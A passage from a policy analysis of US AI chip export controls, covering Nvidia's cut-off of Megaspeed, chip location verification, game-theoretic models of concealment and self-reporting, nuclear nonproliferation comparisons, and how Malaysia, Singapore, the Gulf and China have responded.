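Nvidia cut Megaspeed off 17 months before the US government did. A private company can stop selling as soon as it has doubts, without holding a committee vote, publishing its reasons or worrying about trade talks with China. For a customer that depends on one supplier, the effect can be as severe as a government ban. Legal 500 warns that a cut-off like this can come without official notice or any sign on the lists companies use to screen customers.

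This is also its weakness, because Nvidia did not have to publish its decision and a distributor or server maker could have kept dealing with Megaspeed in good faith. Entity List additions are public, so everyone can learn of them at once. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports a claim by McGuire that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. McGuire asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, which is not clear from the joint statement. If the ban covered only the parent company, it was much less effective than the words "no sell" suggest.

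Nvidia also had mixed motives. Megaspeed was one of its larger customers and advertised itself as an Nvidia cloud partner, so raising doubts about it could cost Nvidia sales, but ignoring them could expose Nvidia to penalties. Nvidia acted the month after BIS asked for its records, and the timing doesn't show which worry mattered more. It may have discovered something while collecting the records, or decided that a customer under investigation was no longer worth the risk. Either way, the government's request probably prompted a check that Nvidia was supposed to make on its own.

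Bessent has asked whether Nvidia knew its client and made a serious effort to stop chips leaking through "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export compliance and security risks. Mint reports that President Trump called on the company to keep investigating its own compliance, but said the government had no evidence that its chief executive had broken the law.

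If a supplier tells BIS what it learns from screening a customer, BIS can enforce the controls faster. If the supplier only drops the customer, the customer may look for another seller, and BIS may never hear about it.

### Could a chip show where it is?

Most of these tools rely on documents or occasional visits. Location verification would instead use the chip itself. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

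maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a computer in Singapore gets a valid reply after 12 milliseconds, and the chip took 2 of those to sign the number. The signal spent the other 10 travelling there and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds even at that speed, so the chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai.

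A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or in Malaysia on a congested network. Operators can add delay but cannot remove it, so they can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Repeating the test from computers in several cities narrows the area, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

The method fails if someone can extract the chip's key, since another device could then respond in its place. The test also shows only where the chip was at that moment. A chip switched off for repair and one packed in a smuggler's crate both fail to respond, so somebody still has to investigate why. An honest operator may object to any function that lets an outsider query its hardware, because it has to trust that the function cannot do more than report a location. A signed reply does not require access to the customer's data or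 the ability to disable the chip, but the operator would want independent experts to confirm that the design includes neither.

Such regular checks could have helped settle the Megaspeed dispute. Continued responses from the chips in Malaysia would have given the company better evidence than its own account of past inspections. If thousands of chips had stopped responding, investigators would have known when to start looking and which serial numbers to trace.

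The checks would not have helped answer the question about Alibaba. A server in Malaysia gives the same reply whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou, and the delay does not show who paid for the hardware. For rented computing, BIS would still depend on what operators know about their customers and are willing to disclose.

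## What do theory and earlier embargoes predict?

Whether a company is honest about its computing depends on what it would gain from honesty or concealment and how likely the authorities are to detect concealment. Economists have studied this choice among polluters, and political scientists have studied it among governments that wanted nuclear weapons. Their work suggests that controls encourage cooperation from companies and governments that still have something to lose, and concealment by those the controls have already cut off.

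### When does hiding pay?

Take an AI developer that can either declare its computing to the US authorities, perhaps through its supplier, or hide it. Declared access is worth D to the developer, after allowing for whatever limits a licence sets. Hidden access is worth H. With probability p the authorities discover the hidden access and act on it, and the developer then gets no benefit from it and loses L in money, business or future supplies. Hiding pays if

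(1 − p)H − pL > D

which is the same as

p < (H − D) ÷ (H + L)

The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate anyone's real gains. They set H at 100 and L at 200.

| Value of declared access (D) | Hiding pays if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.17 |

If the authorities catch one hider in four, for instance, hiding is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25. A developer will therefore hide if it has no lawful access or a licence worth only 20, but will declare if its licence is worth 50.

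Raising the penalty can have the same effect as a licence, but the increase has to be large. Without any declared access, the penalty L would have to rise from 200 to 500 to bring the threshold down to 0.17.

### Denial or licensing?

A policy of denial sets D at zero. Denial can leave the developer with more or less computing than a licence would, depending on p. Suppose p is 0.2 and the values of 100 and 50 also measure the developer's computing. Under denial, hiding is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the developer hides and ends up with an average of 80 units that BIS cannot see. If BIS offered a licence worth 50, the developer would declare and have 50 units that BIS could see.

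Suppose p is 0.4. Hiding is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so under denial the developer gives up and gets nothing. A licence would give it 50 units without preventing any concealment. Denial therefore makes more sense where detection is good, and licensing where it is poor. Detection is probably poor for rented computing, because BIS relies on what operators tell it.

The penalty also depends on policy. A Chinese developer with no lawful access to US chips has no licence to lose, and the US may be unable to enforce fines against it. If that lowers L to 50, hiding is the better choice whenever p is below 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67. For a licence holder that would also forfeit future licences, L might be 250. With D at 50, the threshold is 50 ÷ 350 = 0.14.

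States with civilian nuclear power seem to follow this pattern. Nicholas Miller (2017) found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that they are no more likely than other states to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that this is because energy programmes attract monitoring that can detect a weapons programme, and because they make a government more vulnerable to sanctions. In the model's terms, declared access raises both p and L.

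Declared access to chips can also help a developer cheat. In a roundtable on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Andrew Coe recalls that officials in Washington learned from India's 1974 nuclear test that peaceful exports could help spread the bomb. Similarly, a developer with a licensed cluster could keep undeclared chips beside the declared ones and use the same engineers for both. Licensing then works only if inspectors can tell declared chips from undeclared ones.

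A licence also has to depend on good behaviour. If the developer expects to keep D whether or not it hides, D cancels out of the inequality and the threshold goes back to 0.33. Coe makes a similar point against Miller's claim that inducements work less well than sanctions. He argues that France and Pakistan ignored American inducements because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped pursuing nuclear weapons.

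### What the model leaves out

In the model, the developer is free to choose, but in practice its government may make the decision. If Beijing forbids a laboratory to accept American conditions, D is zero whatever Washington offers. A government could also order a laboratory to build in secret and promise to cover its losses, in which case L would hardly matter.

The developer can also use domestic chips. If it values Chinese accelerators at 60, it will refuse a licence worth 50, and it will hide American chips only if p is below (100 − 60) ÷ 300 = 0.13. Good substitutes therefore reduce both smuggling and cooperation. They may also lower L, because a developer that can manage without American chips has less to fear from losing them. If L fell to 100, the threshold would rise to 0.20.

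Distrust also raises the threshold. A developer that sees only a 40% chance of keeping its licence will value 50 units of access at 20, which moves its threshold from 0.17 to 0.27. Governments have had reason for similar distrust. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, recalls that Iraq dismantled its weapons of mass destruction after the first Gulf War but did not escape crippling sanctions. The United States later abandoned an agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. North Korea had by then started a secret enrichment programme, but CNAS points out that the United States had failed to meet its own commitments first.

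Bell et al. (2023) count domestic political consensus among the foundations of American nonproliferation policy because it made US commitments credible over the long term. AI chip policy has had no such consensus. BIS never enforced its AI Diffusion Rule, and it has suspended the affiliates rule without repealing it. A company deciding whether to reveal its owners or tenants has to guess which rules will apply when BIS reviews the disclosure.

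In the model, the company that gains from hiding also bears the penalty, but under the remote-access rule the developer gains while the operator or chip supplier bears the duty. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has a large L even if its tenant has almost none. This favours placing the duty on the operator, as long as it can find out who the tenant is.

### Why would anyone confess?

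Some companies have already broken a rule, so the question for them is whether to report it. The standard analysis comes from two Harvard scholars, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If s is the full penalty, p the probability that the authorities discover the violation, and r the reduced penalty for reporting it, a violator will report if

r ≤ p × s

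Suppose a data-centre operator faces a penalty of $10 million and a 20% chance of discovery. Silence costs it $2 million on average, so it will confess if confessing costs no more than that. A 50% discount is therefore useless: the operator would pay $5 million for certain to escape a risk worth $2 million. It needs a discount of 80%. If the chance of discovery were 50%, half off would be enough. (An operator that dislikes uncertainty would accept slightly less generous terms.)

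Such a large discount need not weaken deterrence. A company considering a violation compares its gain with the expected penalty, which is $2 million whether it plans to confess and pay that amount for certain or stay silent and face a 20% chance of losing $10 million. The discount also reduces the number of inspections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 operators have broken the rule and inspectors examine one in five. They make 200 inspections if nobody confesses, but 180 if all 100 violators do, because they then examine one in five of the remaining 900.

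Deterrence suffers if r falls below p × s. A full amnesty sets r to zero, so a company that expects one has no reason to obey. An amnesty for past rentals to Chinese tenants would therefore weaken deterrence least if it covered only conduct before a date that had already passed and operators did not expect another amnesty.

If inspectors overlook a quarter of the violations they examine, the operator's expected cost of silence falls to 0.2 × 0.75 × $10 million = $1.5 million, and the offer has to improve to match. Legal doubt also lowers this cost. Lawyers dispute BIS's claim that some rentals before November 2026 were already illegal. An operator that gives BIS an even chance of winning that argument would halve the $2 million and report only if reporting cost $1 million or less, including lawyers' fees and lost customers.

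The best discount also depends on what the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when investigators have little evidence, and a small one when they have a lot. An operator whose chip supplier has just given its sales records to BIS may face a 70% chance of discovery, so a 30% discount would persuade it to confess. The same discount would have failed before BIS asked for the records, when discovery was less likely.

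Handling self-reports also costs money. If the chance of discovery is 20%, self-reporting saves the authority money only when handling a report costs less than a quarter as much as an examination. That may be hard to achieve in export control, where disclosures can involve years of contracts and shipping records. Self-reporting also saves little when one observer can watch everyone at once, as a police officer at a roadside can. Automatic location checks on chips would come close to that, so BIS would gain little from voluntary reports of where chips are, though reports of who uses them could still be useful.

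Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real violators stay silent. The discount may be too small, the violator may underestimate the risk, or it may know that its own violation is unusually hard to find. It may also not know that it has broken a rule, as BIS accepted in the case of Exyte China. Clearer rules can help in that situation, but a bigger discount cannot.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants to stop hiding and take a licence. It must pay a settlement, r, for its past before it gets the licence's value, D, so it compares hiding with D − r. If the licence is worth 50 and the settlement is 30, coming forward is worth only 20, which puts the threshold back at 0.27. Licensing new projects while severely punishing old ones could therefore discourage developers who are already hiding from coming forward.

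### Why threats can work when sanctions fail

Sanctions have a poor record by the usual count. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) cites a standard survey in which 34% of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 succeeded, but only 24% of those imposed after 1973 did. A sceptical review of the same data put the success rate at 5%.

Drezner argues that these figures leave out most of the successes. In his model, one government demands a change of policy and threatens to cut off trade. If the target refuses, the first government must carry out its threat or back down. Sanctions hurt both sides, so both would prefer to settle beforehand. If each side knew the other's resolve and they could divide the disputed issue freely, the target would either give in at once or never be threatened. Governments impose sanctions only when something prevents a bargain, such as a bluff, an issue they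 cannot split or a promise that neither side believes.

Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets that the threat alone did not deter. Suppose 100 distributors consider diverting chips, and the threat of losing Nvidia's business stops 90 of them. BIS punishes the other ten, and two of those stop. Counting only the punished distributors would give a success rate of 20%, although the policy stopped 92 of the 100.

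Successful threats are hard to count because governments often keep them quiet. Only five of the 116 cases in the standard survey of sanctions ended at the threat stage, although the survey rates four of those five as complete successes. Drezner looked for better data in disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where the United States makes its threats openly. Many of these disputes ended before any sanctions began, and they yielded significantly larger concessions than the disputes in which sanctions were imposed.

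Trade disputes may be a poor guide to national security disputes, since the stakes are lower and nobody expects a war. Drezner replies that most political sanctions also seek modest changes, and that statistical studies have not found that military threats make sanctions more successful. His reply is reasonable for a demand that Malaysia check reexports of servers, but much less convincing for a demand that China accept a permanent disadvantage in AI.

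Drezner's own theory gives a reason to separate those two cases. He argued earlier, in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998), that a government that expects more conflict with its opponent will worry that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. Washington and Beijing both expect further conflict over technology, so a threat that would make a friendly government concede within a week could lead to years of deadlock with China.

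A study of concessions also cannot show whether chip controls keep computing power from China if China never changes its policy. Deterrence, coercion and denial are different purposes of sanctions, and denial is rarely possible, according to slides published by MIT. A threat can deter a supplier from selling, which contributes to denial, but the customer can still look for another supplier.

### The nuclear programmes that never started

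Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer comparison, because they are secret projects that use controlled technology. Nearly a dozen countries began such programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Miller credits much of this decline to American threats.

His article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) tests the idea using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new set of cases in which the United States sanctioned a weapons programme, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions against proliferators credible. If the threat worked, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start a programme after that date, while sanctions against programmes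 already under way should still have failed most of the time.

Miller found that since the late 1970s, the governments that pursued nuclear weapons have been isolated ones with little American trade or protection to lose, and that sanctions have seldom stopped them. In his later book, he counts three successes in 22 cases of imposed sanctions, or about 14%, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues. Miller argues that the rate is low because the threat of sanctions had already deterred the governments that sanctions could have swayed.

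Imposed sanctions can still work if they surprise the target. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and both gave in. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that a credible threat can halt an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. Sanctions can also hurt more than the target expected, for instance because other countries join in.

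The effect of American threats is hard to separate from other changes in those years. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and the main exporters began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. Miller found a similar pattern when he allowed for whether each country had joined the NPT. But Fuhrmann points out that the treaty's existence may have changed the behaviour of every country, members or not, which that test would miss. Some of the decline that Miller attributes to threats could therefore be due to the treaty.

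Washington also failed to punish some countries despite strong reasons to do so. Jayita Sarkar, the historian in the roundtable, lists several, of which Pakistan is the most telling. American officials knew about its weapons programme but gave it military aid in the 1980s because getting its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan was more urgent. BIS's long delay in listing Megaspeed, during a trade truce with Beijing, may have had a similar cause. A company deciding whether to hide a violation benefits as much if the government knows about it and does nothing as if the government never finds it.

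Julia Macdonald suggests in the same roundtable that Taiwan may have believed the American threats and continued anyway because it thought it could keep its progress largely hidden, but the United States found out. A government can overestimate its ability to keep a secret, just as it can underestimate a penalty, so even a fully credible threat will fail against some targets. Better detection would be more useful against such a government than a stiffer penalty, which may only persuade it to hide more carefully.

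Miller's evidence supports the prediction that TSMC, cloud companies and governments that want American investment will cooperate, because they know they depend on the United States. It gives little reason to expect cooperation from a Chinese laboratory that BIS has already cut off.

### When allies are the suppliers

Most of the companies that must apply the chip controls are in friendly countries, whose governments have their own commercial interests. Those governments have not always cooperated with US export controls. In the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, a European company that depended on the United States was still subject to its own government, which gave it instructions contrary to Washington's.

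Nuclear exports caused similar trouble in the 1970s, when Washington quarrelled with France and West Germany over their actual and proposed sales of nuclear technology to countries including Pakistan, South Korea and Brazil. Sarkar argues in Saunders and colleagues that the United States struggled to control the trade through the 1970s and 1980s. Much of the technology had civilian uses, and exporters and their governments were eager to sell it. The main exporters had agreed on guidelines, but according to some accounts these had little effect until the 1990s.

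Sarkar also questions whether Washington could have hurt its allies much. After the oil shock of 1973, it needed Western Europe and Japan to help manage the world economy, so each side depended on the other. The United States and foreign chipmakers also depend on each other, though less evenly. The United States supplies designs and tools that foundries cannot replace, but it relies on TSMC to make most of Nvidia's processors. It can threaten a small packaging company more easily than TSMC, since cutting off TSMC would stop production of American-designed chips.

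*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) reports that repeated statistical tests have found either no link between international cooperation and the success of sanctions, or a negative one. One possible reason is that governments seek allies for the hardest cases, which they are most likely to lose anyway. Studies of whether the target gave in also don't show whether cooperation helps an embargo keep goods out of its hands. The controls on chipmaking tools would achieve little if Japan and the Netherlands sold China the machines that American companies are barred from selling.

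### How chips differ from centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Once a country can build one good centrifuge, it can copy the design in its own workshops, and export controls become much less effective. American officials concluded from China's first nuclear test in 1964 that even a country with modest industrial resources could build a bomb. North Korea later secretly started an enrichment programme while under heavy foreign pressure.

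Advanced AI chips are much harder to copy than centrifuges, because so few companies run the necessary foundries or make the machines those foundries use. Supply controls are therefore more promising for chips, at least until China can produce enough good ones itself.

The quantities that matter also differ. Enough enriched uranium for a few bombs changes how a country's neighbours treat it, so a single leak may defeat nuclear controls. A few hundred smuggled accelerators are of little help to a developer whose rivals have large clusters. A chip control can therefore be effective if it stops most of the trade, even if some chips are regularly smuggled.

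A secret AI cluster also has to stay hidden for longer than a secret enrichment plant. A weapons programme can stop enriching once it has enough material, but an AI developer needs computing power continually to train new models and serve users of existing ones. If inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding a secret cluster, their chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Chips age quickly, so the developer has to keep buying new ones from smugglers, and each purchase risks exposing it.

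Other differences make concealment easier. AI chips have many ordinary buyers, so an illicit order may look like a legitimate one. A developer that rents computing power abroad leaves no shipment for customs officers to find. By the time the cloud provider discovers the concealment and cuts off access, the developer may have finished training its model and copied it home.

There is also no NPT for AI chips. Most countries promised under the treaty not to build nuclear weapons, which gave other governments a common standard and made broad sanctions easier to justify. China has made no such promise about computing power and rejects the American rules as illegitimate. A Malaysian official who enforces them is helping to apply another country's policy, and may find that hard to defend at home. (A later section considers whether an agreement on AI could change this.)

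### Six predictions

The table lists several expectations about the chip controls, drawn from the theory and the nuclear record, each with an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Large suppliers that depend on US technology change their conduct when a rule appears, before any penalty | They wait until BIS punishes one of them |
| Penalties fall mostly on intermediaries with little to lose, and reform few of them | Most penalties fall on large, dependent companies, or most of those punished reform |
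| Chinese developers reveal more about their computing when a lawful route opens, and less when one closes | Developers that the rules do not affect change just as much |
| Operators report past violations mainly when a supplier's records make discovery likely | Reports arrive at the same rate whatever the risk of discovery |
| Host governments cooperate more if they need US chips and if their checks earn easier licences | Governments with neither reason cooperate just as much |
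| As Chinese chips improve, licence applications and smuggling both decline | Demand for smuggled US chips stays high |

The February 2027 deadline for existing tenants will be an early test of the model. If the model is right, most operators that quietly continue without a licence will be ones that do not need more American chips.

Researchers testing the prediction about developers would need a comparison group, because AI companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Suppose the share of Chinese developers that name their hardware fell from 60% to 30% after a new rule, while the share elsewhere fell from 60% to 50%. The general trend would explain 10 percentage points of the Chinese decline, and the rule might explain the other 20.

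Counts of smuggling cases are harder to interpret, since they depend on how hard the authorities look. If the authorities catch 10% of smugglers one year and 40% the next, a rise from 10 cases to 20 would mean that the number of smugglers fell from 100 to 50.

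## Have foreign suppliers and host governments cooperated?

Two of the largest suppliers have turned away business because of the controls. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before BIS listed the company, and TSMC has reportedly refused advanced work for Chinese designers that lack a US licence. Both companies are closely watched, so their conduct may not be typical.

### Suppliers with a blacklisted customer

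The broadest evidence on suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). The economists collected by hand every addition and removal of Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related BIS lists. They found 732 organisations, of which 497 were companies and the rest universities and institutions. They then used a commercial database of supply relationships to find the US companies that had been selling to these organisations.

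They compared each of these suppliers with US companies of similar size in the same industry that had no newly listed customer. A tariff or a slump in demand should affect both groups about equally, so any extra change among suppliers with a newly listed customer probably came from the listing.

Affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as BIS intended, but they also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), a summary of the economists' own research, reports that affected suppliers ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers than comparable suppliers did, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones.

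The economists suggest that these suppliers feared an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one, and that they might be liable if it did. The listing may also have made them aware of the risk of further controls. In either case, they gave up legal sales.

This caution was expensive for affected suppliers, whose share prices fell by an abnormal 2.5% after a listing. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the group lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability, employment and bank credit also declined. Three years later, they had not replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

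All of these suppliers were American. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-US companies outside the controls earned more from Chinese customers after those customers were listed. Their example is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, whose sales to listed customers grew until the Dutch government restricted its exports under US pressure. ASML broke no rule, but its sales show why BIS did not rely on foreign companies to hold back voluntarily.

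The data end around the time BIS was extending its reach over foreign-made goods, so they don't show how foreign suppliers behave once US law covers them. The data may also overstate how far American suppliers withdrew, because if a supplier kept selling through a distributor that the database missed, the relationship would appear to have ended.

### Malaysia's rules and missing records

Malaysia has more to lose from the controls than most host countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) out of 350.4 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom*, the United States was the largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit. China and Singapore each contributed around 38 billion.

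It is much less clear how many of these data centres depend on Chinese tenants. Industry and government sources told the newspaper that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases an estimated 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with most of the country's data centres. But a source familiar with DayOne, a large operator there, said TikTok accounted for less than 40% of its bookings and used ordinary processors, not AI chips. A member of Johor's state government did not know how much capacity went to companies the US restricts.

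In July 2025, well before the remote-access rule, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. A trader who moves these chips from Johor to China without a permit therefore breaks Malaysian law, and Malaysian customs officers can act without waiting for BIS.

On 12 November 2026, days after the Megaspeed affair became public, Malaysia's Trade Minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. The Jakarta Post reports that operators would have to disclose details such as their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. A bill on data centres is due in Parliament in 2027. Johari said the disclosure duty would cover only chips under US export controls. That limit suggests the government designed the duty mainly to satisfy Washington, since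 a count for Malaysia's own planning would presumably include other AI chips.

After BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, the trade ministry had its investment agency tell operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of them. The notice goes further than the US listing, which restricts the supply of controlled items but does not itself forbid a landlord from housing servers that a listed company already owns. It is unclear what an operator would risk by ignoring the notice, because the ministry promised action only against parties that break the law.

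The Malaysian government lacks information it needs to enforce chip controls. Johari told Parliament on 1 December that officials did "not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of the importers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had already acknowledged that his ministry lacked details from operators about their customers in China.

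This admission casts doubt on how well the permit rule had worked in its first 16 months. Suppose that Malaysian companies imported 5,000 controlled chips and obtained permits to send 500 abroad. Inspectors should then find 4,500 in the country, and a shortfall would mean that some had left without a permit. But inspectors who didn't know that 5,000 had been imported couldn't detect a shortfall. Officials would then catch exporters whose shipments customs officers happened to open, and miss most of the others.

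Official assurances about Megaspeed's chips are weak evidence. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That may be true, but a government that doesn't know who imports the chips would be unlikely to have such evidence even if the chips had left.

The operators had ordinary reasons for not disclosing their customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Star that the law had not previously required disclosure and that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. Some only rent out space, power and cooling to a company that brings its own servers, and may never learn who uses those servers. Tan recommends a confidential channel for operators to report to the authorities without exposing their clients' business.

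The expected damage to Malaysia's economy looks small. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, which combines a six-month disruption with a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Individual projects could suffer more. A Kuala Lumpur banker told the same newspaper that his institution had put new data-centre deals on hold and would not want to finance a blacklisted company. Lenders may therefore screen some companies before Malaysia passes any new law.

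### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore's most substantial contribution is a criminal case that does not depend on US export law. In July 2026, prosecutors charged four companies with fraud by false representation, and police seized S$56 million in assets, as Chua reported in *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the accused misled their server suppliers.

Prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies on 13 November. According to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays Singaporean reports, the two companies bought 917 servers worth more than US$100 million in 41 transactions. The police allege the companies had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of the earlier misrepresentations. The authorities say the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. No court has yet ruled on the new charges, and the next hearing is on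 4 January 2027.

Singapore can use its fraud law to punish people who deceive suppliers, without claiming to enforce a foreign government's policy. It has its own reason to do so, since a trading centre suffers if manufacturers cannot trust what buyers there tell them. But fraud law does not apply when a company truthfully tells its supplier that a Shanghai developer will rent the servers, and only US law restricts that rental.

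Singapore's government has distinguished between violations of other countries' laws and violations of its own. In a statement quoted in Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), two ministries said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent other countries' laws, but they promised action against companies that "flout our laws".

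The ministries were also talking to US officials about "trusted access" to advanced chips for Singapore companies. They have a commercial reason to ask for it, because the new destination licence favours American cloud companies over local ones.

The United States has not always cooperated readily with host governments. US and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025, but according to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests. The complaint mainly concerned Super Micro, a US server maker with an office in Singapore. Malaysia's request for a list of chip buyers points to a similar problem, since the sales records that would help host governments are in the United States.

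### The Gulf bargain

In the Gulf, the United States explicitly offered chips in return for accepting its conditions. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, agreed to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers as it sought American technology and investment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

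The arrangement works like the licence in the model of hiding and declaring, since each company could lose its declared access. G42 also carried out part of the bargain in advance by giving up Chinese suppliers, which is better evidence of commitment than a promise. But the authorisations show only what the two companies agreed to, and outsiders mostly cannot see the inspections and reports needed to tell whether they have complied.

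### China's laws against foreign reach

Over several years, China has given companies legal grounds to refuse this kind of cooperation. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) and adds how each law might affect a foreign data-centre operator.

| Chinese law | What it permits | Possible effect on a foreign operator |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Restrictions on foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones without a commercial reason | Loss of trade with China after it drops a tenant |
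| Blocking Rules (2021) | Orders that forbid anyone in China to apply a foreign measure | Its Chinese office may have to ignore the US rule |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Private lawsuits against those who apply discriminatory foreign measures | A former tenant claims damages |
| Regulation on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction (April 2026) | A list of "malicious" foreign organisations and orders against improper measures | Penalties for helping to promote a US measure |
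| Supply-chain regulation (April 2026) | Action against people who collect supply-chain information in China unlawfully | Legal risk when it investigates who owns a tenant |

The Blocking Rules apply when a foreign law stops Chinese companies from trading normally with a third country. A US rule that stops a Shanghai developer from renting servers in Malaysia fits that description closely.

China's commerce ministry first used the Blocking Rules on 2 May 2026, when it forbade anyone in China to apply US sanctions to five oil refineries accused of buying Iranian crude. A bank with operations in China then had to choose between an American order to freeze the refineries' assets and a Chinese order not to. After a visit to China that month, President Trump indicated that he was considering lifting the sanctions, according to media reports cited by Morrison Foerster. He may have had reasons unrelated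 to the Chinese order, but the reports gave Beijing no reason to stop issuing such orders.

The ministries have also blocked requests for information. In May they prohibited everyone in China from assisting a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, which makes security scanners. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reports that they did the same in August over an investigation of the online retailer JD.com.

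These precedents threaten the remote-access rule more than the refinery order does. A chip seller has to ask how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and the data centre may have to ask a tenant in Shanghai who owns it. If China prohibited answers to such questions, Chinese law would require the tenant to stay silent. The US rule would still lead the seller to presume the worst, so the data centre could lose its chip supply because its tenant was not allowed to answer.

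Private lawsuits are another source of pressure. Haiyue, a state-controlled Chinese energy company that the US has not sanctioned, lost about US$40 million when two American banks froze or surrendered a payment under US sanctions. In February and March 2026, it sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai had accepted the cases but not ruled on them when Morrison Foerster described them. Similarly, a tenant that loses its servers could sue the operator's Chinese subsidiary even if the head office in Malaysia made the decision.

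### Rare earths, purchases and warnings

China can also withhold materials. Its October 2025 controls covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with US technology (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). Beijing was claiming the kind of authority over foreign manufacturers that it condemns Washington for claiming.

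China suspended these controls in November 2025 and on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the US affiliates rule also ends. An older licensing system for seven other rare earths still applies. China's ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until 27 January, but exporters still need licences, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

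The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, shows how Chinese pressure can affect a European government. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order that allowed the government to block decisions at the company. Within days China banned Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting certain components, which alarmed European carmakers. The minister suspended the order in November, citing progress in talks with Beijing. The Netherlands did not retreat completely, because a Dutch court kept its own measures in place. Malaysia could expect no gentler treatment from China if it strictly enforced US rules.

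China has discouraged its companies from buying some Nvidia chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Such discouragement weakens the American offer of access in exchange for cooperation, because a developer gains little from a licence that its government does not want it to use. Beijing nonetheless objected to losing rented access to chips abroad. It may want Chinese developers to use domestic chips at home while keeping access to foreign chips abroad until the domestic supply is large enough.

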